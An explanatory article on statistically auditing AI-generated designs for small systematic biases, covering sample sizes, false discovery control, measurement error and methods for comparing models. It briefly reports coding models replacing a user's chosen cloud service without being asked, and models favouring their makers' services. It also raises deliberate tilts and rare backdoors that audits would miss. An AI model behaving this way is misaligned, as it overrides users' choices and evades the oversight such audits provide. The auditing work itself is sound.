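# Statistical auditing of AI-generated designs for small systematic biases

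## Why a small bias can pass every design review

Statistical auditing of AI-generated designs means measuring the same feature in many designs from one AI system and comparing the results with a standard to see whether the system is consistently biased in one direction. The designs can be program code, circuits, machine parts or app screens. In an ordinary design review, reviewers check one design at a time to see whether it does its job. A bias that is small and harmless in each design will pass every such review.

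The benchmark *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how much room such review leaves for bias. The researchers gave fifteen leading AI models 160 written tasks each, for 2,400 designs in all. Each task asked for one screen of an application, which they judged against a list of yes/no criteria. A mortgage application form, for instance, had eighteen criteria, including that it show the down payment as exactly $84,000 and offer a control for moving to the next step. The lowest-scoring model met 93.4% of its criteria on average and the highest 99.2%, while human designers working on the same tasks met 98.0%.

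None of the tasks mentioned visual style or page organisation, so the models were free to choose both. The researchers cut each page into its parts, matched them with the parts of another page, and computed a distinctiveness score from 0 (the same design) to 1 (nothing in common). Layout made up 90% of the score and colour the rest. Two designs for the same task by models from different companies scored 0.592 on average, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.582 to 0.602. A model's design and a human's design for the same task scored 0.764. The researchers had also written every task in two versions, with the same goal but a different kind of product. A model's two designs for such a pair scored 0.581, while two human designs scored 0.902. A model's designs for two unrelated tasks scored 0.811, which is still lower than the human score for paired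 tasks.

These comparisons are limited because the study contains no two human designs for the same task, so nobody knows how similar those would have been. Several people made the human designs and could draw on public libraries of examples, so the 0.902 may partly reflect differences between people. The researchers also work for Kombai, a company that sells AI design tools. None of this affects the pass rates, which did not reveal the resemblance.

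### A bracket for a pump

Resemblance alone is not a bias in any particular direction. Suppose that a manufacturer uses an AI system to design wall brackets for pumps. The AI system is the *designer*, a term that can also refer to a person or a team. Each order arrives as a *brief*, the written task that the design must fulfil, for example to hold a 20-kilogram pump, fit four bolts at given positions and cost less than $30. The *acceptance criteria* are the tests and requirements that a bracket must meet for approval, such as a load test, a vibration test and a minimum plate thickness of 4 millimetres.

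Aluminium and stainless steel both meet those limits, as does a range of thicknesses. Material and thickness are therefore *free properties*, features that the acceptance criteria leave to the designer.

Now suppose that human engineers, given the same briefs, choose aluminium half the time and draw plates that average 6.00 millimetres, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single plate from the average) of 0.50. The AI system chooses aluminium 53% of the time, and its plates average 6.05 millimetres. Each difference is a *tilt*, a consistent lean in one direction in a free property across many designs. A tilt could come from a quirk of the training data or from a deliberate scheme. The *portfolio* is all the brackets by one designer that an auditor examines together. The *baseline* is what the auditor compares the portfolio with, here the engineers' brackets, and without it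 the auditor could not tell whether 53% was a tilt.

The figures are invented, but real design tasks do leave room for choice. *LMBuild* (2026), a benchmark for structures that AI agents design, has a library of 23 materials and accepts several of them for the same part, because real products often allow more than one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection* (2024) found that the models' material recommendations often differed considerably from those of human experts.

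Even a detailed brief can leave many design choices open. Rusia and colleagues wrote an example brief for a clinic's staff-access screen that fixed the navigation, colours, type sizes and components, yet they could still list 51 different structures that a competent designer might defend. Using weights from a language model, they estimated that the most likely structure had only an 8.3% chance of being chosen, and that two independent designers had about a 3% chance of choosing the same one. These estimates are only as reliable as the weights, which are not based on real designers' choices.

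Some tilts in real AI work are very large. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code on their own) to extend a small web application. The task involved six coding choices, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. Each choice had two acceptable options, and the tests accepted either. With no earlier code to imitate, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice, and 359 of 360 runs followed that preference. All 360 passed the tests. When the researchers filled the application with code that used the opposite option, the agents switched in 359 of 360 runs. So a tilt can depend heavily on the material an agent is given along with the brief.

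Other studies have found similar biases. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) tested three models on 202 hardware tasks. The models' designs outperformed the reference solutions on one of the two chips, but only because their circuits were smaller, not better. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined which libraries (packages of ready-made code) models import when nobody tells them which to use. Across a large set of programming tasks, the models used fewer than 40 libraries.

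A reviewer who sees only one such program can't notice the pattern, though anyone who saw 360 of them side by side would. *WeAudit* (2025), a study in which ordinary users looked for harmful patterns in AI-generated images, supports this. Users often spotted a problem only after they compared one set of images with another, and 74% of the 164 reports they filed relied on comparisons between prompts.

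### What averaging does

The bias in the brackets is too small to see even when they are compared side by side. For example, the AI system's plates are 0.05 millimetres thicker on average, and the standard deviation of thickness is 0.50 millimetres, so the bias is 0.1 standard deviations.

Give a reviewer one bracket, equally likely to come from the AI system or from the engineers, and ask who designed it. If thickness is the only clue and follows a bell curve, the best rule is to guess "AI" whenever the plate is thicker than 6.025 millimetres, the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint lies 0.05 standard deviations from either average, and the guess is right with probability

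Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. Tossing a coin would give 0.50. Material is an even poorer clue: guessing "AI" for every aluminium bracket is right 51.5% of the time. A more experienced reviewer would do no better with these clues, because a single bracket holds almost no information about the tilt.

Having a second copy of the same AI system review the design does not help either. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) says that when AI-written statistical code is checked by a tool built on the same model, the checker has the same blind spots and will miss any mistake the model consistently makes. A bias towards aluminium would be even harder to catch than a mistake, because the checker would find nothing wrong with an aluminium bracket.

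An auditor with 1,000 brackets is in a much better position. The average of many independent measurements varies far less than a single measurement does. Its *standard error*, the typical distance between the average of a sample and the true long-run average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of designs:

standard error = 0.50 / √1,000 ≈ 0.016 mm

tilt / standard error = 0.05 / 0.0158 ≈ 3.2

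The tilt is as small as before, but the noise around it is about 32 times smaller. With 100 brackets, the same tilt would be one standard error from zero, which often happens by chance, while with 10,000 it would be ten standard errors from zero.

This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the baseline exactly and that the designs are independent, but usually neither is quite true. If the engineers' average itself comes from a sample of 1,000 brackets, the distance falls from 3.2 standard errors to 2.2. A thousand near-copies of one bracket also carry much less information than a thousand separate designs, which is a concern because AI designs resemble one another so much.

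The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designer had no tilt. For a difference of 3.2 standard errors, it is about 0.0016. People often misread it as the probability that the designer has no tilt. *Power* is the probability that an audit detects a tilt of a given size if the tilt exists. With 1,000 brackets, an auditor who reports every difference with a p-value below 0.05 would detect the thickness tilt about 89% of the time.

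The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the differences that an audit reports. It matters once the auditor measures more than a few things. Suppose the auditor measures 200 free properties of the brackets, of which 10 have a tilt of 0.1 standard deviations and 190 have none. The audit will find about 9 of the 10. It will also flag 5% of the 190, which is another 9 or 10, so about half of its findings will be false. An auditor who measures that many properties needs a stricter threshold than 0.05.

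### Three hundred brackets

A small bias can't be seen in a single bracket, but it matters when a manufacturer builds thousands. Over 10,000 brackets, a lean of 3 percentage points toward aluminium changes the material of about 300. None of these is a bad bracket, but the aluminium supplier has sold material for about 300 more brackets than it otherwise would have, and if the alloy turns out to corrode in sea air, 300 more pumps are at risk from the same cause. At that volume, the lean is six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

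Lulla and Zhang (2026) make the same argument about software in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*. A coding tool that favours certain libraries spreads them through many separate programs, multiplying their risks and benefits more than any single developer's choice could. A bias can also do harm by leaving possibilities out. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated product ideas were individually strong but less varied as a set. That is a bad trade-off for a company that needs one outstanding idea, because similar ideas leave other possibilities unexplored.

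Many small biases do not matter, even when added up across all the designs. An extra 0.05 millimetres of plate is less than 1% more metal, which a manufacturer might reasonably ignore. Statistics can establish that a bias exists, but whether it is worth acting on depends on the practical effects of the property it shifts.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this general situation in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a setting low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that only a system's average behaviour over a long time counts. He argues that such a setting can still go badly wrong through a great many small changes that people do not understand. The definition also assumes that developers can retrain the system before the damage becomes irreversible, which is more plausible for software than for brackets that have already been installed.

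Christiano treats this problem separately from single catastrophic decisions, and an auditor should do the same. If one of the 1,000 plates is 3 millimetres thick instead of 6, and the bracket will snap as a result, the average thickness still drops by only 0.003 millimetres. That is a fifth of a standard error, so the audit would not detect it. It would also miss a backdoor in one program out of a thousand. Load tests, security reviews and careful reading of individual designs are meant to find flaws like these, and a clean statistical audit is no reason to cut back on them.

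### Who has proposed such audits

Several groups have proposed parts of this practice, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no complete published protocol. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (2026) recommends that organisations add bias audits to their existing code review and security checks, because ordinary testing can easily miss some of the biases in AI-written code. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting such code, includes a study that provides a baseline by comparing public code attributed to AI with matched human projects. However, its checks look for risks, which they grade as high, medium or low, and not for a harmless preference for one of two good options.

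The closest thing to a full protocol is the study plan that Lulla and Zhang registered before collecting any data. They will give two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, a series of programming tasks in which the tool must either import a library or write the function itself. Task wording may not name a library or hint at either option, and co-authors who did not draft it check it until two rounds in a row produce no objections. When the researchers tell a tool to use a library without saying which one, they will record its choice. They will count a preference as systematic if, at most decision points, one library gets more than half of the choices and leads in both tools and both programming languages. They sensibly do not treat an even spread as the neutral case, since the available libraries are rarely equally good.

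The plan has no human baseline, though, and by default it runs each combination of tool, task and instructions only once. It also mainly asks a different question, whether a user's instructions can change what the tool chooses. An auditor has to borrow the remaining methods from other fields: matched comparisons from research on hiring discrimination, power calculations from clinical trials, false discovery control from genetics, and sampling across a whole production run from industrial quality control.

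## Choosing the properties to measure

Even a simple bracket has dozens of features that an auditor could measure. Most of them are not worth the trouble, and each one adds to the false alarms. Four steps cut the list down:

1. List the properties that the acceptance criteria leave open.
2. Score each property by what a lean would add up to, who would gain from it, whether the auditor can measure it on every design, and how much room the criteria leave.
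3. Keep a short list.
4. Before anyone looks at the portfolio, write down how to measure each property and which direction to expect.

### What the tests leave open

To list the properties to measure, the auditor starts with the acceptance criteria and asks what a designer could change while still meeting each one. For instance, a load test sets a minimum strength for a bracket but no maximum. People who deal with the designs afterwards, such as buyers and maintenance crews, can then add any properties they would notice changing.

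For program code, much of this list already exists. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and grouped the qualities that functional tests miss under three headings: readability and maintainability, efficiency, and security. In Kadam's own tests of current models on tasks from real code repositories, agents wrote working but insecure code for about four tasks in ten. On an older benchmark that the review describes, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve.

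All three headings describe qualities that people want more of. A bias can just as easily affect a choice between equally good options, so the list should also include suppliers, libraries, licences, file formats, default settings and similar choices.

### Scoring the list

The first question to ask about a property is what effect a small bias in it would have when added up over many units. Slightly rounder corners would have no cumulative effect. A bolt that a spanner can barely reach might add five minutes to each service, or more than 800 hours when 10,000 pumps are each serviced once.

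The auditor should also ask who would gain from a bias. A property belongs on the list if a bias in it would earn money for a particular company, especially the company that built the designer, even if the effect on each design is small. Knowing who would gain helps the auditor decide which direction to look in, though it doesn't prove that anyone caused the bias.

If the auditor can measure a property in only some of the designs, the results may give a false picture of the rest. To avoid this, Lulla and Zhang run trials first and will keep a choice in their study only if fixed rules can classify both tools' trial output without a person settling doubtful cases. An auditor can sometimes replace a vague property with a measurable one. For example, "easy to service" can become the free space around each bolt head in millimetres.

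Finally, the existing criteria may leave less room for variation than they seem to. If most briefs need a plate of at least 5.8 millimetres to pass the load test, the official minimum of 4 millimetres hardly matters. The auditor can judge how much room there is from how much the baseline designs vary, without looking at the portfolio.

Here is how an auditor might score the brackets, from 0 (none) to 2 (a lot):

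| Property | What adds up | Who gains | Measurable | Room left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Make of bolt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Space around bolt heads | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| Plate thickness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Strength beyond the load test | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Drop |
| Corner radius | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Drop |
| Bolt positions | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Drop |

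A zero for measurability or room rules out a property, and the others rank by the sum of their first two scores. This excludes bolt positions, because the brief fixes them. Extra strength ties with plate thickness, but measuring it requires simulating every bracket, and it depends largely on material and thickness, which are already on the list. These scores are judgements, so it helps if two people score the list separately and then discuss their differences.

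When two properties are related, a bias in one can shift the average of the other. Suppose that aluminium plates are on average 0.4 millimetres thicker than steel ones, because aluminium is weaker. A bias of three percentage points towards aluminium would then raise the average thickness by 0.012 millimetres, about a quarter of the 0.05-millimetre bias in the example. The auditor should therefore report thickness for each material separately as well as overall.

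### Which company's service the code uses

The software equivalent of a bolt supplier is the company whose online service a program calls. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) audited this choice in *The Invisible Hand*. They collected 30 scenarios in which a program typically relies on an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting, and found at least five services from different providers for each. They combined the scenarios with six kinds of coding task to make 17,014 prompts. In one kind of task, the model had to write new code. In the other five, it received code that already used a particular service and had to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove dead code.

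Seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 610,715 responses, of which 591,083 contained usable code. For new code, the researchers measured how unevenly each model spread its choices with the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. If n providers appear in a scenario, and xᵢ is how often the model chose provider i, counting from the least to the most popular, then

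G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ).

The index is 0 when the model uses all providers equally often and approaches 1 when it always chooses the same one out of many. The median was 0.80. Speech recognition was the most uneven scenario, with an average of 0.91. In that scenario, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its responses.

In tasks with existing code, the models replaced the user's service with another provider's without being asked in 11,582 responses, about 2% of the total. This happened most often in debugging and translation. The models replaced Vercel's services in 16% of cases but never replaced those of Twilio or MongoDB, each of which appeared in more than 4,000 cases. The researchers also showed examples of the altered code to people with research or development experience, who judged it acceptable in 87% of their votes.

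On a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include many that had triggered replacements, an instruction to answer fairly and objectively barely changed the Gini index and made replacements more common in all seven models. But telling the model to keep the specific service in the code cut the replacement rate by 19.9 percentage points on average.

### Uneven choice is not tilt

A Gini index of 0.80 is hard to interpret by itself because the index's maximum depends on the number of providers, n. The maximum is (n − 1)/n, so 0.80 means that one provider got everything if there are five providers, but with 20 providers the index can go as high as 0.95.

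A bigger problem is that the index has no direction and no baseline. The index is 0.03 whether a designer picks aluminium for 53 brackets out of 100 and steel for 47, or the reverse. A designer that uses aluminium 90% of the time has an index of 0.40, even if the engineers also use aluminium 90% of the time and there is no tilt. If the designer instead splits its choices evenly, the index is 0, even though it uses steel 40 percentage points more often than those engineers do.

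To measure a tilt, the auditor has to name an option and subtract the baseline's share from the designer's. For the brackets, that gives 53% − 50% = 3 percentage points towards aluminium. The replacement count in *The Invisible Hand* has a built-in baseline, because the user had already chosen a service. For new code, Zhang and colleagues compared some choices with market shares. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the code for cloud hosting, while Amazon had 32% of the market and more than 30% of the code. This suggests a lean away from Azure, but market share is a rough baseline because it reflects what companies spend, not what a programmer would choose for a small task. The prompts for new code also asked for "open-source services", so they didn't clearly call for a commercial cloud.

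Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, chose both the direction and the baseline in advance. They tested whether models favour services from the company behind the model or its close partners, compared with three models whose makers had no such services in the test. When the task was passing messages between programs, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and all the other models used Google's. Google's models therefore showed no tilt on this task, because the comparison models made the same choice. Over all 20 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the comparison models when writing single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often when building whole projects as an agent. The researchers caution that these numbers are not evidence of intent.

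### Properties that people see

The look of a product or a screen has no label that a program can find, unlike the name of a service in code. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a method called SODA for measuring appearance. They asked three image models for pictures of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears, using a plain prompt and eight prompts that each added a phrase naming a group of people, such as "for women". They generated 20 images for each combination of model, object and prompt, for a total of 2,700.

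The researchers broke each image down into eight attributes. Four were the same for every object: the colours of the product and the background, and whether each carried text. GPT-4o suggested the other four from 18 sample images for each combination of model and object, and then labelled every image. For cars, the suggestions included body type and headlight design.

SODA measures unevenness and difference from a baseline separately. Its concentration score reaches 1 when every image has the same attribute value. Google's Imagen 4 had the highest average, 0.662, and made all 20 cars "for women" red and all 20 cars "for men" charcoal grey. The divergence score measures how far the attributes differ from those produced by the plain prompt. It was highest on average for the elderly (0.328) and lowest for middle-aged people (0.235), which suggests that the plain prompt already produces something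 close to a product for middle-aged people.

The divergence score has a baseline but still doesn't show the direction of a difference, so an auditor who wants to report a tilt has to go back to an attribute, such as the share of red cars. Because the score cannot fall below zero, chance alone makes it positive, so the researchers repeatedly shuffled the images between the two prompts and recalculated it. OpenAI's model scored 0.175 for backpacks "for young adults", but 23% of the shuffles produced a score at least as high, so that result could easily be chance.

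The researchers told GPT-4o to find attributes that could tell the groups apart, and the sample images they gave it seem to come from the same set they then analysed. Attributes chosen this way tend to exaggerate the differences, so an auditor who automates the search for unlisted properties should confirm the results on fresh designs. Stable Diffusion had the lowest divergence, but 12.44% of its images broke the instructions, for example by including people. An auditor should remove designs that fail the acceptance criteria before measuring anything else.

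### Checking the measurement

Automatic measurements make mistakes, and the damage depends on whether the mistakes are equally common on both sides of the comparison. Suppose that a program reads each bracket's drawing and decides whether the material is aluminium. Its *sensitivity* is the share of aluminium brackets that it labels correctly, and its *specificity* is the share of steel brackets that it labels correctly. If p is the true share of aluminium,

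measured share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 as its example. At those values, the AI system's 53% aluminium is measured as 50.05%, and the engineers' 50% as 47.5%. The tilt shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.55 because, when the error rates are the same for both sources, every difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.85. The direction is still correct, but the auditor needs about 38% more brackets to detect the smaller difference.

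Unequal error rates are worse. Suppose both sides use aluminium half the time, but the program mistakes steel for aluminium more often in the AI system's descriptions. Specificity is then 0.89 for the AI system's brackets and still 0.95 for the engineers'. The measured shares are 50.5% and 47.5%, so the audit reports a three-point bias that does not exist.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found errors of this kind in a study that asked AI models about invented cities, films and scientists. An automatic scorer judged whether each response made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though the 33.3% came from only 21 responses. In a separate check on 300 matched cases, the difference between two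 prompts was 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer but 2.3 according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model, so they may also contain errors.

Errors can even reverse a result. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) describes an AI judge that reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a habit that did not affect the official scores.

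People can find such errors by labelling a random sample of designs from each side. Two people should label each design independently, without knowing who designed it or what the program decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form showed the machine's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 10,000 of their program's labels, and neither reported a mistake. That is reassuring, but a label is more likely to pass a review than to match one that a person assigns from scratch.

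Catal and colleagues had two people independently label 400 pieces of code, and the two agreed on 93.25%. The researchers settled the disagreements, then adjusted their program until it matched 99.25% of the final labels. Since they adjusted it on the same 400 pieces, a new sample would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy. In the SODA study, one person agreed with 95.4% of 2,161 automatic labels. Choi and colleagues also reported the error rates for each group of people, which are more useful for an audit. These rates stayed between 1.8% and 2.1%.

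Checking a small sample is not enough when the tilt is small. An auditor needs to label roughly 320 steel brackets from each side to have an 80% chance of telling a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 11%, the gap that produced the false tilt above. It is much easier to choose a property that a program can read exactly, such as the material code in a parts list.

If the errors are unavoidable, the auditor can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula:

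corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With each side's own error rates, this correction turns the misleading 50.5% and 47.5% back into 50% and 50%. But the auditor only has estimates of those rates. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, Crayton got a corrected difference of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the measurement is inaccurate.

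An auditor needs new labels whenever the designer changes, because error rates from the old version may not apply to the new one. When Li corrected the scores of new coding agents with error rates from their previous versions, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

### Writing the plan down

An auditor who can change the measurement after seeing the results can find almost any bias. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. By choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings, a researcher could have found a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. The same choices could have reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Honest researchers are also at risk, because even the best models tested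 led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses.

The written plan should therefore name the exact tool, its version and any prompt it uses. This applies to conventional software too. In a comparison Kadam cites, the security scanner Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of a set of AI-written programs, while another scanner, CodeQL, flagged between 9.1% and 17% of the same code. For speed, counting processor instructions is far steadier than timing a program with a clock. In one study in the review, instruction counts varied by 0.03% across repeated runs, while clock times varied by 12%.

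Borderline cases need rules as well. Lulla and Zhang decided in advance that copying a library into a project counts as using an outside library, but using a module that comes with the programming language does not.

For the brackets, suppose that the AI system's developer has a commercial partnership with a bolt manufacturer. The plan might look like this:

| Property | Measurement | Expected direction |
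|---|---|---|
| Material | Share of brackets with an aluminium code in the parts list | None, so test both |
| Make of bolt | Share of brackets with the partner's bolts | Towards the partner |
| Space around bolt heads | Smallest gap in the 3D model, in millimetres | None, so test both |
| Plate thickness | Average in the 3D model, in millimetres, overall and for each material | None, so test both |

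The auditor can try out the tools on spare designs and fix any faults before finalizing the plan. The auditor should then date the plan and store it where nobody can alter it, and may want to keep it from the designer until the audit is over. The auditor can still pursue ideas that come up after the data are in, but should report them as new and test them on designs other than the ones that suggested them.

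## Searching for differences nobody thought to list

A hand-made list of properties covers only what somebody thought of. If the AI system tends to put the drain hole on the left side of its brackets and nobody listed drain holes, the audit will miss it. The auditor can also compare the designs with the baseline and look for anything that is more common in one set than in the other. Language models can do most of the reading. But the search will turn up many candidate differences, and some or all of them may be due to chance in the sample.

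### Why a finding needs new data

Suppose a program measures 200 unrelated properties of 1,000 brackets, and the designer has no tilt in any of them. At a threshold of 0.05, about 10 of the 200 will look like tilts anyway. The largest will typically be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.0035. The real thickness tilt in the earlier example was only slightly larger, at 3.2 standard errors.

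If the auditor tests those ten candidates on the same brackets, all ten will pass, because the test only repeats the calculation that selected them. On 1,000 new brackets, each candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and about 60% of the time none of them will.

An auditor who knows that the program tested exactly 200 properties can also correct for that number. The usual correction is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which controls the false discovery rate. The auditor sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

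p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × q,

where q is the false discovery rate that the auditor will accept. The auditor then reports the i properties with the smallest p-values. With 200 properties and q = 0.05, a lone finding needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, so 0.0035 is not enough.

This doesn't work when a language model reads many designs and reports one striking difference. Nobody knows how many other differences the model passed over, so M is unknown. If the differences it reports are then tested on new data, M is the number reported.

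*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives a small example in which reusing the same wine data to test five hypotheses produced three "discoveries". When each hypothesis was tested on its own held-out data, the p-values ranged from 0.13 to 1.0, and none was significant.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often AI agents make this kind of mistake. The agents looked for patterns in another model's output, such as when it draws cats of a particular colour or writes a longer recipe in French than in English. The researchers tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgement, the false discovery rate was roughly 0.4 to 0.95, depending on how they searched. On the text tasks, asking the target model about its own habits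 gave the worst results, with 7.5 patterns per run, of which about one could be reproduced.

The researchers then had the agents spend half their queries searching for patterns and half testing them, using a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that works however the hypotheses are related. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, though it stayed higher on some image tasks. It also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. The researchers' method, DISCO, recovers much of that loss by dropping weak candidates early and not fixing the number of candidates in advance. On the text tasks, it found 7.1 true patterns per run, against 3.0 for the best of the half-and-half searches. The patterns may still not hold when the prompts are written differently.

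### Propose, then test blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a method that covers both the search and the confirmation. They compared a language model with a modified version of itself. In a design audit, the baseline designer would take the place of the original model and the audited designer that of the modified one. The method has six steps:

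1. Collect a large set of prompts and group them by topic.
2. Give both models the same prompts, with the same settings.
3. Divide each group's prompts into a search part and a confirmation part. All responses to one prompt go into the same part, because they tend to resemble each other.
4. Show a strong language model 20 responses from each side, taken from the search part, and ask for a short description of how they differ.
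5. Give a second, cheaper model that description and a single response from the confirmation part, without revealing which side wrote it. The second model scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits each side. Repeat this 80 to 400 times, with half the responses from each side.
6. Test whether the scores separate the two sides, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the descriptions with q = 0.05.

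The researchers report how well the scores separate the sides as an *AUC*, the probability that a random response from one side scores higher than a random response from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each description cost about 9 cents to produce and test.

A description that passes helps tell the two sides apart, but parts of it may be false. Descriptions often combine several differences, because the combination separates the sides better than any single difference does. An auditor who gets "plainer aluminium brackets with thicker plates" should split it into three properties, write down how to measure each one and which direction the difference is expected to go, and test them separately on new designs.

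### Planted differences and real ones

To test whether the method finds real differences, Pope and colleagues planted some. They told a second copy of the same model to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each. The prompts in each run covered the topics of all 36 personas, so 35 topics were not directly related to the planted one.

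In every run, at least one of those 35 topics produced a confirmed description that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the topics did. The share ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when told to, to 88% for a desire to influence the world. Another language model labeled the matches. On a sample of 60, it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, so the 65% is approximate.

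These were very large differences, with an average AUC of 0.94. The researchers also tried the method on three real modifications, where the signals were weaker. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs:

| Modification | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Sentence openings to complete (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
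| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Changing ten stored facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

The model with ten altered facts provides the best evidence for the value of an open-ended search. One of the edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where a man had lived. Afterwards, the model brought up Albanian and Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts and described entertainers as political figures. The result of a standard test based on yes/no answers barely changed.

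The Harry Potter results are less secure. According to the confirmed descriptions, the modified model left more sentences unfinished and got more facts wrong, which is plausible. But when the researchers used two other models for the blind scoring, the total number of confirmed descriptions fell from ten to one with one model and two with the other.

### Ready-made labels or plain comparison

Another way to search starts with a large list of ready-made labels. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a few active features out of many thousands, and each feature tends to match a recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 61,521 labelled features from one model to describe texts by any author.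 To compare two datasets, they calculated the share of texts in each that contained a given feature, then subtracted one share from the other. Like a tilt, this difference has a baseline and a direction.

They first tried this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers written in different tones. The five features with the largest differences scored an average of 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone, where 1 means a feature is the same concept as the known answer and 0.5 means it is a related one. They then compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models and found, for example, that Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often.

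If two datasets did not differ at all, about 3,000 of the 61,521 features would still pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check the top findings, but it used the same responses that had suggested them. An auditor would need to repeat the check on new responses.

Jiang and colleagues found that comparing texts with a language model alone cost two to eight times as much and turned up smaller differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the comparison that uses only a language model, and the two methods then performed more similarly. In their version, a language model lists the differences between two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A program groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into one hypothesis.

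They judged the hypotheses from both methods by five criteria:

- Frequency is the share of new response pairs in which the behaviour appears.
- Accuracy is how often the hypothesis then points to the right model.
- Interestingness is how much a confirmed difference would matter to someone using the models.
- Abstraction is whether the hypothesis describes general behaviour or particular words and symbols.
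- Acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that hold up even on the data that produced them.

Frequency and accuracy are worth reporting separately. The net lean towards one model is

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1),

so a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the same model has a net lean of 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every pair and points to that model 55% of the time has the same net lean. For a design audit, the first might be a special habit with one type of brief, and the second a slight preference everywhere.

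On three pairs of models, the plain comparison and the autoencoder method had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The plain comparison's hypotheses were more abstract and usually had a higher acceptance rate. For example, it found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables, while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the plain comparison detected that the average length of another model's responses had fallen from 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68.

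Using both methods makes sense if the budget allows. The plain comparison is easier to start with because it needs no autoencoder. But a hypothesis about particular characters or words is often more useful for an audit, since a program can count them exactly.

### Small tilts and shared blind spots

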